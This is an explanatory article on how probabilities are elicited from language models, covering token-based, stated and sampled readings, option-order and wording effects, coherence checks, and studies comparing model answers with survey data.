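# Asking language models for conditional probabilities: consistency checks and what the answers show about stored knowledge

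## What is asked, and how a model's answer is read

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions, which produces the *instruction-tuned model* behind a chatbot. The training text contains a lot of information about how people live, work, vote and fall ill, so users have begun to ask models for statistics. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who wants to know how likely a 45-year-old, non-smoking woman is to have diabetes.

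Almost any current model will give a conditional probability when asked for one. How good the number is depends on what the model learned in training, how the questioner asked the question, and how they turned the reply into a number.

### The quantities

A *marginal* is a probability or an average over a whole population, with no condition attached: the share of all adults who exercise every week, say, or the average rent in a country. A *conditional probability* restricts the count to the cases that meet some condition. P(Y | X) stands for the probability of Y among cases where X holds, and

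P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

provided that P(X) is not zero. The order matters. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but hardly any tall people are professional basketball players.

A *conditional expectation*, E[Y | X], is the average value of Y among cases where X holds, such as the average rent of households in Chicago. When Y is a yes-or-no variable, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, its conditional expectation equals the conditional probability of yes. A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of several traits, such as being under 40 and exercising, or being under 40 and not exercising. Anyone who has it can calculate all the other quantities, so Plečko and colleagues treat it as the most refined kind of statistical knowledge. It is also the hardest to obtain, because even ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations.

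The facts in a question form its *conditioning set*. Each added fact shrinks the group, so fewer people in any survey fit the description. A conditional probability only describes people as they are, and frequencies alone cannot settle the causal question of what would happen if they changed. Even if weekly exercisers have lower blood pressure than other adults, an inactive person who took up exercise might not reach the exercisers' average.

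### Three ways to get a number

One way to read a model's answer is to use its next-token probabilities instead of its written reply. Plečko and colleagues give the example of asking whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. Suppose the model's *answer-token probabilities*, the probabilities that its next token is A or B, are 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B. Dividing each by their sum makes them add up to one, so the model's probability for yes is read as 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, or 25%.

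The rescaling hides the fact that the two labels together hold only 0.04 of the probability. The other 0.96 is on tokens that are not answers, perhaps the opening of a refusal or of "It depends". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this remainder "unexpressed mass". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags cases where the valid answers hold less than 0.90 of the probability and excludes them from any analysis that needs the whole distribution. The 25% in the illustration is based on labels that hold far less than that.

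Models can favour an option because of its label or its place in the list, so Plečko and colleagues repeat each question with the options in every possible order, or in 120 random orders if there are more than that, and average the results. Some answers take several tokens. If a model writes 23 as "2" and then "3", the probability of 23 is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2", and "2" counts as two only if the answer stops there. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, estimate that a single distribution over 300 airports takes 300 to 900 passes through the model.

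All of this requires access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has them, but vendors limit access. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI has since restricted access further. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, it tells programmers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons, or works through intermediate steps before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off.

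The simplest alternative is to ask the model for the probability and use the number it gives, called a *stated probability*. Plečko and colleagues offer 22 options, running from exactly 0% through ranges five points wide to exactly 100%, and use the midpoint of the chosen range, so "0%–5%" becomes 2.5%. This is coarse for rare things. If one person in a thousand has a disease, 2.5% is 25 times too high even though the model picked the right range. But the method needs only one call and works on closed models. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists another advantage, that the model can reason before giving a number, and a drawback, that the number may change from one reply to the next.

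Both methods were in use by February 2023, when Sempere, in *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, compared the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and also asked GPT-3 directly for a percentage. Asking directly worked poorly. A template that made the model start from historical frequencies did somewhat better, but Sempere judged the results mediocre and dropped the project. The choice of method now often depends on access to the model. For example, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses rescaled "Yes" and "No" probabilities for non-reasoning models and stated probabilities for reasoning models.

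The remaining way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. It needs no special access, but it is slow and expensive. For a frequency near one half, the standard error after n samples is √(0.25/n). With a hundred samples it is 0.05, so the 95% interval extends about ten percentage points on either side. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 9,600 samples. Plečko and colleagues give the width of the hundred-sample interval as 0.1, but its full width is about 0.2.

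OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a question takes 100 tokens and the reasoning and answer take 200, each call costs 1.1 cents. Plečko and colleagues asked closed models to state probabilities for 63 tasks of up to 250 questions each, or at most 15,750 questions. At that price, one stated probability per question would cost about $170, and a hundred samples per question would cost about $17,000.

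### Where the readings part

If a model answers immediately, without reasoning, and the temperature is 1, the frequencies of its answers over repeated samples converge on the answer-token probabilities. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. With enough samples, the two methods therefore give the same result, though they require different amounts of computation. The probabilities a model states in its answers can differ greatly from both.

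Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, with a traveller departing from Indianapolis. They first asked 300 times for one destination. At temperature 0.2, all 300 replies were Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport. When they instead asked for a probability for every airport on the list, 20 calls at the low temperature named a total of 35 destinations. The comparison shows only that the two methods give different results. The wider spread looks more like real air travel, but Huang and colleagues were testing whether distributions are reproducible and did not check this one against passenger data.

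Games of chance provide a clearer test, because the correct probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin. Both answered heads in all ten samples, with a token probability above 99%, and including the word "fair" in the prompt barely changed that probability. When told to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave the number 4 a probability of 0.92 instead of one sixth.

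A model can describe a distribution correctly and still sample from it badly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described distributions to a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and asked it to draw samples. For five of six common families of distribution, the model could name the family and its parameters nearly every time. Yet when sampling from a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.678. Larger models without special training did no better, and the best remedy short of training removed only 19% of the error. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. But the prompts in Arabi and colleagues' test supplied the distribution, so a correct description shows reading comprehension and is not evidence that a model would state true figures about the world from memory.

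Reading answers from token probabilities errs in a similar direction on survey questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually concentrated on a few options when real opinion is spread out. The paper uses stated distributions instead, because an earlier comparison found them closer to human answers.

*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It applied both readings to Llama-3.3-70B on 191 hard science questions and found similar trends, with more variance in the token-based figures. However, each of those questions has one correct option, so a probability there measures doubt about a single fact rather than how a population divides.

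### Words, responses and events

Wagner and Abend (2026) suggest in *Express Your Doubts* that these gaps arise because the readings estimate different things. Their example is a coin that favours heads, say one that lands heads 60% of the time.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The probability of a piece of text, such as "heads" being the next word in a text about the toss, depends on how people write. If writers mention heads more readily than tails, it will exceed 60%. If the model is instead asked to call the toss, the probability of the response "heads" ought to be 1, because the best policy is to call heads every time. That policy succeeds on 60% of tosses, while calling heads at random 60% of the time would succeed on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The probability of the event itself is still 60%, and the dependable way to get this figure from the model is to have the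 model write it down. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, since the model is predicting a probability.

The text probability can differ from the event probability because writers don't see every outcome and don't always report outcomes faithfully. Wagner and Abend point out that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Instruction tuning adds a different distortion because it rewards individual replies, and the reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the best one.

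A small change in wording can give a model a different task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's probability for "are" should match how often that word follows the phrase in the training text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get nearly all the probability, provided it is the most common continuation. Earlier researchers expected the two probabilities to agree and treated the difference as a defect.

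A similar argument applies to confidence. Suppose one model states a person's date of birth without qualification, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. Both may generate that date with high probability because it is their best guess, and only the added words express doubt. On this view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities comes from mistaking the probability that a model generates an answer for its confidence that the answer is true.

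This can badly distort the results for population questions. Suppose 15% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, and a model has that figure exactly right. If it is asked whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, its best answer is "no", with a probability near 1. The rescaled reading is then close to 0%, so the model seems to lack the figure even though it would have stated it correctly if asked for the percentage.

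Wagner and Abend establish what each reading is meant to estimate, but their argument cannot show that stated probabilities are accurate. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that token probabilities are worse. A stated number is also text, so if people write certain round or alarming percentages more often than true ones, a model may do the same.

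Another of their examples needs care when applied to survey questions. If 10% of Americans believe that the Earth is flat, a model should not give a 10% probability to the Earth being flat, still less assert that it is flat in one of every ten conversations. But if the model is asked what share of Americans hold this belief, 10% is the right answer, and the model could be quite certain of it.

### Four rules and a worked example

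Probabilities of linked events constrain one another, so a set of answers can be checked before anyone looks up a true figure. Four rules do most of the work:

- Complement: P(not Y | X) = 1 − P(Y | X).
- Conjunction: P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), which can never exceed P(X) or P(Y).
- Law of total probability: P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X). The marginal equals the subgroup probabilities averaged by subgroup size.
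- Bayes' rule: P(X | Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) / P(Y), which turns a conditional probability round.

Take an invented set of answers. A model states that 35% of adults are under 40, that 60% of these exercise weekly, and that 50% of older adults do. By the complement rule, 65% of adults are 40 or over, and 40% of the under-40s do not exercise weekly. By the conjunction rule, 0.35 × 0.60 = 21% of all adults are both under 40 and weekly exercisers. Filling in the rest gives the whole joint distribution:

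| | Exercise weekly | Do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 21% | 14% | 35% |
| 40 and over | 32.5% | 32.5% | 65% |
| All adults | 53.5% | 46.5% | 100% |

The 53.5% in the bottom row is the sum of 21% and 32.5%, by the law of total probability. The share of exercisers who are under 40 is 0.21 / 0.535, or about 39%, by Bayes' rule.

Now suppose someone asks the same model directly what share of adults exercise weekly, and it answers 65%. The gap between the direct answer and the rebuilt one, here 11.5 points, is the *residual*. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and the error can't be only in the age split, because any weighted average of 60% and 50% lies between them. If the direct answer had been 58%, an under-40 share of 80% would have eliminated the residual, though few countries have such a young population.

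The residual sets a minimum size for the error, though it does not identify which answer is wrong. If the age split is correct, the direct answer or one of the two subgroup answers must be off by at least 5.75 points, half the residual. If the age split may also be wrong, the minimum falls to 2.5 points. The true overall share cannot exceed both true subgroup shares, yet the direct answer is 5 points above the higher subgroup answer, so at least one of the three exercise figures must be off by at least half that gap.

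### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys these rules, and *accurate* if its numbers are close to the true ones. In practice, researchers compare the numbers with *reference data* from a census, a survey or administrative records. True frequencies obey the rules, so a model whose probabilities were all correct would also be coherent.

Incoherence is good evidence of error, but answers can be coherent and still wrong, so coherence is only weak evidence of knowledge. If the direct answer in the example had been 53.5%, the whole set would have been coherent. Yet a survey might find that 30% of younger adults and 20% of older ones exercise weekly, and then every exercise figure in the table would be far off. A model could also answer 50% for the under-40s, for everyone else and overall, which would satisfy the law of total probability without being informative.

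*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and frequencies, so things given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Calibrated probabilities can still be inaccurate for particular groups. Suppose the table above is correct and a model answers 53.5% for every adult, regardless of age. The model is calibrated because 53.5% of all adults do exercise weekly, but its answer is 6.5 points too low for adults under 40 and 3.5 points too high for older adults. Researchers also apply the word to a model's confidence in its own replies, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model could be calibrated in this sense on trivia questions without having any information about who exercises.

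### When right answers amount to knowledge

A single correct figure proves little. With ranges five percentage points wide, a random guess falls in the right one about one time in twenty, so a long list of questions will produce some correct answers by chance. The model may also be repeating a figure from its training text, and be unable to answer questions about subgroups or the same question in other words.

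A more demanding test comes from philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would justify calling something inside a model a belief. They propose four criteria, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to internal representations, which are patterns in the numbers the network computes before producing its output. Researchers read these patterns with a probe, a small separate model that takes the internal numbers as input and outputs a label such as true or false.

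Herrmann and Levinstein examine a language model's internals because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. An experimenter can give a person an incentive to forecast honestly by paying them according to their accuracy, but payment gives a model no such incentive. Applying Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to a model's answers therefore extends their proposal, and it works better for some of the standards than for others.

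They define accuracy as being right on questions where one would expect the model to be right. Accuracy alone is too weak, because other properties, such as being "true and easy to verify online", coincide with truth on any usable list of test sentences. An earlier probe seemed to detect truth with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as the claim that Paris is not the capital of France.

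Coherence requires a model's answers to follow the rules of probability and to give the same verdict on two sentences with the same meaning. Unlike accuracy, it can be tested without knowing the true answer. But coherence alone is too weak to identify a representation of what is true, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent.

Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. The evidence they cite is mildly discouraging, because the pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. When a model answers in words, the nearest equivalent to uniformity is doing as well on incomes as on illnesses under the same method of questioning.

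Use is the hardest criterion to apply to stated probabilities. It requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one of their illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. An experimenter then shifts the internal pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the pattern. A list of stated probabilities can't provide this kind of evidence, however accurate it is. A model might correctly state that 60% of younger adults exercise weekly, but then plan a gym for a town full of them that is far too small.

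## The same question in other words or another answer format

A simple test of coherence is to ask the same question in two forms and compare the answers. If a model's estimate of the share of smokers in a group is 20% in one form and 35% in the other, at least one estimate is off by 7.5 percentage points or more.

### A census form put to 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models. They read the models' answers from rescaled answer-token probabilities and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people. GPT-2 was among the oldest models and GPT-4 among the newest, so the results are dated, but studies of answer order still cite them.

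The main measure was entropy, scaled so that 1 means every option is equally likely and 0 means one option has all the probability. The entropy of human answers varies greatly between questions. It is high for sex, because Americans divide almost equally, and low for whether someone has given birth in the past 12 months, because most people answer no. A base model's entropy hardly changed from one question to the next. It depended mainly on the model's size, and larger models gave more even answers.

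Much of this came from the models' tendency to choose whichever option was labelled A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the options while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, then averaged the probability of A over the different orders. On a question with k options, a model that responded only to content would give A an average probability of 1/k. Every model deviated substantially from this, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured A most strongly. For example, GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly male population when the options for sex were in the census's order, but would have seemed to represent a mostly female one if they had been reversed.

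They then averaged each option's probability over the orders, so that every option appeared equally often under each label. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

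The models may still have stored the census figures. The standard prompt contained only a question and its options. It didn't specify whose answer the model should give or ask for a percentage. Several prompts from earlier studies produced similar results, but those readings also came from answer tokens.

If the label bias is strong, averaging over orders can also bring the adjusted answer close to 50% even when the model has some information about the question. Suppose a model's reading for "yes" would be 10% without label bias, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the label A multiplies an option's odds by nine. The reading is then 50% when "yes" is labeled A (even odds) and about 1% when it is labeled B (odds of 1 to 81), so the average is about 26%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would give 10% in this example.

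Researchers had been comparing models' survey answers with those of different groups to find out whose views a model represents. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 50–50, while one group divides 55–45 and another 80–20. The model is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, and so is any other model that answers evenly, whatever text it learned from. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consistently found that models were closest to the groups whose answers were most even. Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues had found base models most similar to people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and these groups had the most even answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom models seemed to represent badly, had the least even answers of any age group and marital status, respectively.

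### Order and wording in newer models

Later studies have also tested whether the order of the options affects the answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer of a 3.5-billion-parameter model by about a fifth of the scale's length, perhaps partly because the model was small.

*AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, found a much smaller effect. Reversing the options raised the average score by only 0.03, and models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. But an average over many questions can stay the same while individual answers move in both directions, and anyone who wants one particular conditional probability relies on an individual answer.

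Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared different kinds of changes to questions. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families several versions of each question at temperature 0 and recorded the share of versions that produced the most common answer.

| What changed | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
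| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order look too low. A model's consistency on this measure can't be lower than its accuracy, because the most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the correct one. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the shuffled factual questions right, even though one of the three factual sets consists of school science questions. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched changed labels to the original options, but for shuffled options they say only that they tracked the correct answer. If they compared the options' letters instead of their contents, a perfectly consistent model would have scored badly. The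 other rows don't have this problem, and they suggest that ordinary rewording changes few answers, while layout and labels matter more, particularly for questions of opinion.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* also reports that probability estimates stayed largely stable under paraphrasing, but not when the evidence in the prompt was reordered.

Translation is a stronger form of rewording. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English, with the same 30 respondent profiles. Answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889 on average, and the average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points on the rating scale. Splitting the questionnaire over several calls also changed the scores. The change averaged 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations when each call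 contained one instrument, and reached as much as 1.26 for one model when each call contained a single subscale.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Changing the form of the answer makes a larger difference. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested how closely models could match the way a given group answers. They used 100 US opinion questions, 100 questions that draw different answers in different countries, and 235 books that 346 people had rated by how likely they were to read them. The groups included Democrats, Republicans, men, women and residents of particular countries.

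They obtained each distribution in up to three ways: reading the answer-token probabilities, asking the model to write 30 simulated answers in a row (such as ABBBA...), or asking it to write down the percentages. The model wrote all 30 answers in a single reply, so each could depend on the ones before it, unlike answers sampled in separate calls.

Their score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 60% of a group say yes and the model's figure is 80%, the differences are 0.2 for yes and 0.2 for no, and the distance is 0.2. Lower is better. These are the averages over all three sets of questions:

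| Model | Described percentages | 30 answers in a row | Answer-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The raw answer-token probabilities scored worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. They put too much weight on one or two options. Flattening them with a temperature setting improved GPT-4's score to 0.273, which suggests that its token probabilities contained information about the groups. Llama 3 scored 0.469 after the same adjustment.

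Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and express it as the percentage by which the error grows when the model has to produce answers instead of describing them. It runs from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Part of the gap is sampling noise, because 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. If this noise is independent of the model's other errors, the two combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-3.5 that gives about 0.313, close to the 0.318 it scored, so noise may explain nearly all of its gap. For Opus it gives about 0.254, far below the 0.325 it scored. Some models therefore have a gap that noise doesn't explain, but it is smaller than the published percentages.

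The scores are also weaker evidence about memory than they seem. In half of the conditions, the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions, so a model could do well by extrapolating from them. Crowd workers who answered the US opinion and book questions scored 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4's described percentages. Meister and colleagues did not find this comparison reassuring, since people are known to be bad at guessing what members of the other political party think.

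In most later tests, asking a model to describe the distribution of answers worked better than having it simulate individual answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the demographic profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. When they asked for percentages instead of single answers, the model's divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.274 to 0.037 (0 means identical). In *CogGym* (2026), the distributions Gemini 3.1 Pro described were closer to people's than those from ten repeated runs in the vast majority of experiments, although ten runs give only a coarse estimate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found an exception among models built to imitate human behaviour, where Centaur-70B ranked second when simulating answers and last when describing their distribution. The advantage of description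 therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, looked at why described distributions do better than answer-token distributions. They had three open-weight models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. The most likely answer was about equally close to the most common human answer with both methods, but the spread differed. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer-token distributions, depending on the model. The described distributions were slightly too even, with entropies of 0.83 to 0.87.

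Wagner and Abend's argument explains the narrow token distributions, because a model that must give one answer does best to put all its probability on the most likely one. That answer should also be the one to which the model gives the highest percentage when it describes the group, but on 37% of the questions it was not. Some of these cases may be near ties, since the described distributions are so flat. The others are contradictions, in which the model gives one answer for a typical member of a group but assigns a larger share of the group to another. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and three sets of questions, the two formats gave the same top answer 71.6% of the time.

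Flat descriptions also raise the earlier problem with subgroups again, because they can match a group simply when its opinions are evenly divided. When the prompt named no country, the distributions that OLMo-3.1-32B described were second closest to Mongolia's among 66 countries and regions, even though the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the nearly even division of Mongolian opinion.

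Numerical answers can also be requested in different formats. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, how likely a statement about an everyday scene was. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in every configuration, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. The study had no true probabilities for comparison, so it can't show whether the less extreme answers were better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking for several estimates does not consistently remove bias. Its prompts also varied the scale, for instance using whole numbers from 0 to 7 or the eight equivalent percentages from 0% to 100%.

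### The same event in two settings

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed the context of the question. They first asked people and models how likely certain events are in general, for example how likely it is that someone who thanks their boss means it. In a second experiment, a speaker mentions to a friend that Anahita thanked her boss, and the question is how likely Anahita is, in general, to mean it when she does this. To compare the two experiments, they used the version in which the speaker doesn't reveal whether she meant it.

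Respondents chose between "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". Chi and colleagues merged these into unlikely and likely, took the majority over repeated answers, and counted how often the majority was the same in both experiments. They did this separately for typical events, such as meaning it, and unusual ones, such as being in tears. Of 28 configurations from five model families, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on had the same majority more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event. Chi and colleagues describe the models' consistency as very low compared with humans'.

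Option order probably doesn't explain the prompted models' results, because each model answered a question 10 or 20 times, with the options reversed in half of the samples. An 80% standard is also not demanding for a two-way verdict, since a model that answered at random would give matching verdicts about half the time.

However, the way the events were selected makes the comparison with humans uneven. The second experiment used 450 sets of events from a pool that Chi and colleagues had selected using human answers from the first experiment. A set entered the pool only if at least two of three raters had called the typical event likely and at least two had called the unusual one unlikely. This favours events on which people have a clear opinion. The models' first answers were not used in the selection, so many of the events could have been borderline for the models. For such events, a small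 shift from "unlikely" to "likely" counts as a complete reversal.

Some changes of setting also change the meaning. Jhang gave models an extra piece of information, introduced either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the second wording moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less, which is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence. In several configurations, hearsay also made models more likely to move the probability in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend.

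### What averaging can remove

Permuting the options is the best available remedy for order effects. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that it is the only workable one for models that return just text, because warning the model that the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step. For rating scales, where a jumbled order would be confusing, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale in half the samples and converts the answers back. Asking for a percentage avoids the need for a list of answers.

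Averaging over several wordings does the same for effects of phrasing. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for comparing two alternatives, such as two versions of a product, using simulated respondents. A difference found with one prompt may be due to its wording, so the test is designed to give a stable result across equivalent prompts. More reasoning is not a reliable substitute. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a high reasoning setting raised the overall score of three models and lowered that of three others.

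Averaging the answers to different wordings doesn't remove an error that all the wordings share. Suppose the true figure is 15%, and five wordings produce 22%, 26%, 28%, 30% and 34%. Their average is 28%. With more wordings, the average would be more precise but still about 13 points too high.

The book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected contain an error of this kind. Models prompted to answer as Democrats gave "very unlikely to read" an average probability of 13% across 235 books and five models, while 33% of the ratings from real Democrats were in that category. Including real answers to similar questions in the prompt reduced the error considerably, and *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) also uses human data to correct models' distributions. Both methods require survey data from the group being simulated or a similar one.

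## Checks on linked events

The rules of probability also link questions about different events. For example, "rain or snow" can't be less likely than rain. To test whether a model's answers obey such rules, researchers usually ask for the probabilities of "A", "not A", "A and B", "A or B" and "B given A" in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence another. They then combine the probabilities into sums that equal zero if the answers are coherent.

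| Sum that should be zero | Surplus of positive terms | Result if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

### English weather and world politics

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied eight sums of this kind to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather, such as "rainy" and "cold" on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

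All four models gave incoherent probabilities, and their errors followed a pattern that psychologists had found in people. When people's probability estimates are combined in sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, the results average about zero. The average is above zero with one extra positive term and about twice as high with two. In both model families, the larger model deviated less.

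Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so variance plotted against the mean forms an upside-down U. People's repeated answers show the same pattern. Part of this shape follows from arithmetic, because numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but only about 0.02 at a mean of 0.02. The variance estimates are also rough, since five answers give a standard error of about 70% of the variance itself if the answers are roughly normal. The curve is therefore weak evidence that models and people share a mechanism.

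### Two accounts of the human errors

Both leading accounts assume that a person has a coherent underlying probability, θ, and estimates it from a few remembered or imagined examples. In the first, called *probability theory plus noise*, the person sometimes misreads an example, say by counting a rainy day as dry. If this happens with probability d, the average answer is

(1 − d)θ + d(1 − θ) = d + (1 − 2d)θ.

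In the second, the *Bayesian sampler*, the person reads the examples correctly but combines them with a prior, an assumption held before seeing any. A symmetric prior of strength β works like β extra examples in which the event happened and β in which it did not. With N real examples, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Both formulas pull answers towards 50%. If d is 0.1 in the first, or N is 8 and β is 1 in the second, the average answer is 0.1 + 0.8θ. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain, and 70% for rain or cold. The average answers are then 50%, 26% and 66%, and the second sum in the table comes to 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10. Every answer includes the same added 0.1, so a sum with one more positive term than negative terms comes to 0.1, a sum with two more comes to 0.2, and a sum with equal numbers of each comes to 0.

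This pull never reverses the order of two average answers, so it can't explain why people often rate "A and B" above A. The first account therefore adds more noise for compound events, and the second uses fewer examples for them (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*). A joint event with a probability of 8% then gets an average answer of 24.8% from three examples, while a component with a probability of 10% gets 18% from eight.

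The two accounts can predict identical averages, so the sums hardly help to choose between them. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the models' answers don't distinguish between them either. They favour the Bayesian sampler because they see a theoretical link between it and how language models learn.

### Does next-word training produce the pattern?

The proposed link starts from the fact that a language model computes the probability of the next token given the prompt. If the order of the data didn't matter, a theorem of de Finetti's would allow this to be rewritten as an average over a hidden quantity:

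p(next token | prompt) = ∫ p(next token | θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ.

Zhu and Griffiths take θ to be the probability of the event. The model then behaves as if it were inferring θ from the prompt and a prior, much as the Bayesian sampler does. They admit that the assumption about order may fail for tokens. They also assume that the model reports θ truthfully and that its most likely answer is close to its average one.

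Even with these assumptions, the argument doesn't explain the incoherence. A reasoner with one joint prior over all the events would give coherent answers, because averages of coherent probabilities are coherent. The Bayesian sampler gives incoherent answers because it applies a separate prior to each question and ignores the links between them, and the equation doesn't show that a language model does the same.

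*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes another way next-word training can lead to incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the first author wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in another. A perfect next-word predictor would give the claim a probability of 70% in the first style and 30% in the second. More data would not close the gap. But the probabilities within each style are still coherent, so this explains conflicts between wordings better than it explains errors that grow with the number of positive terms.

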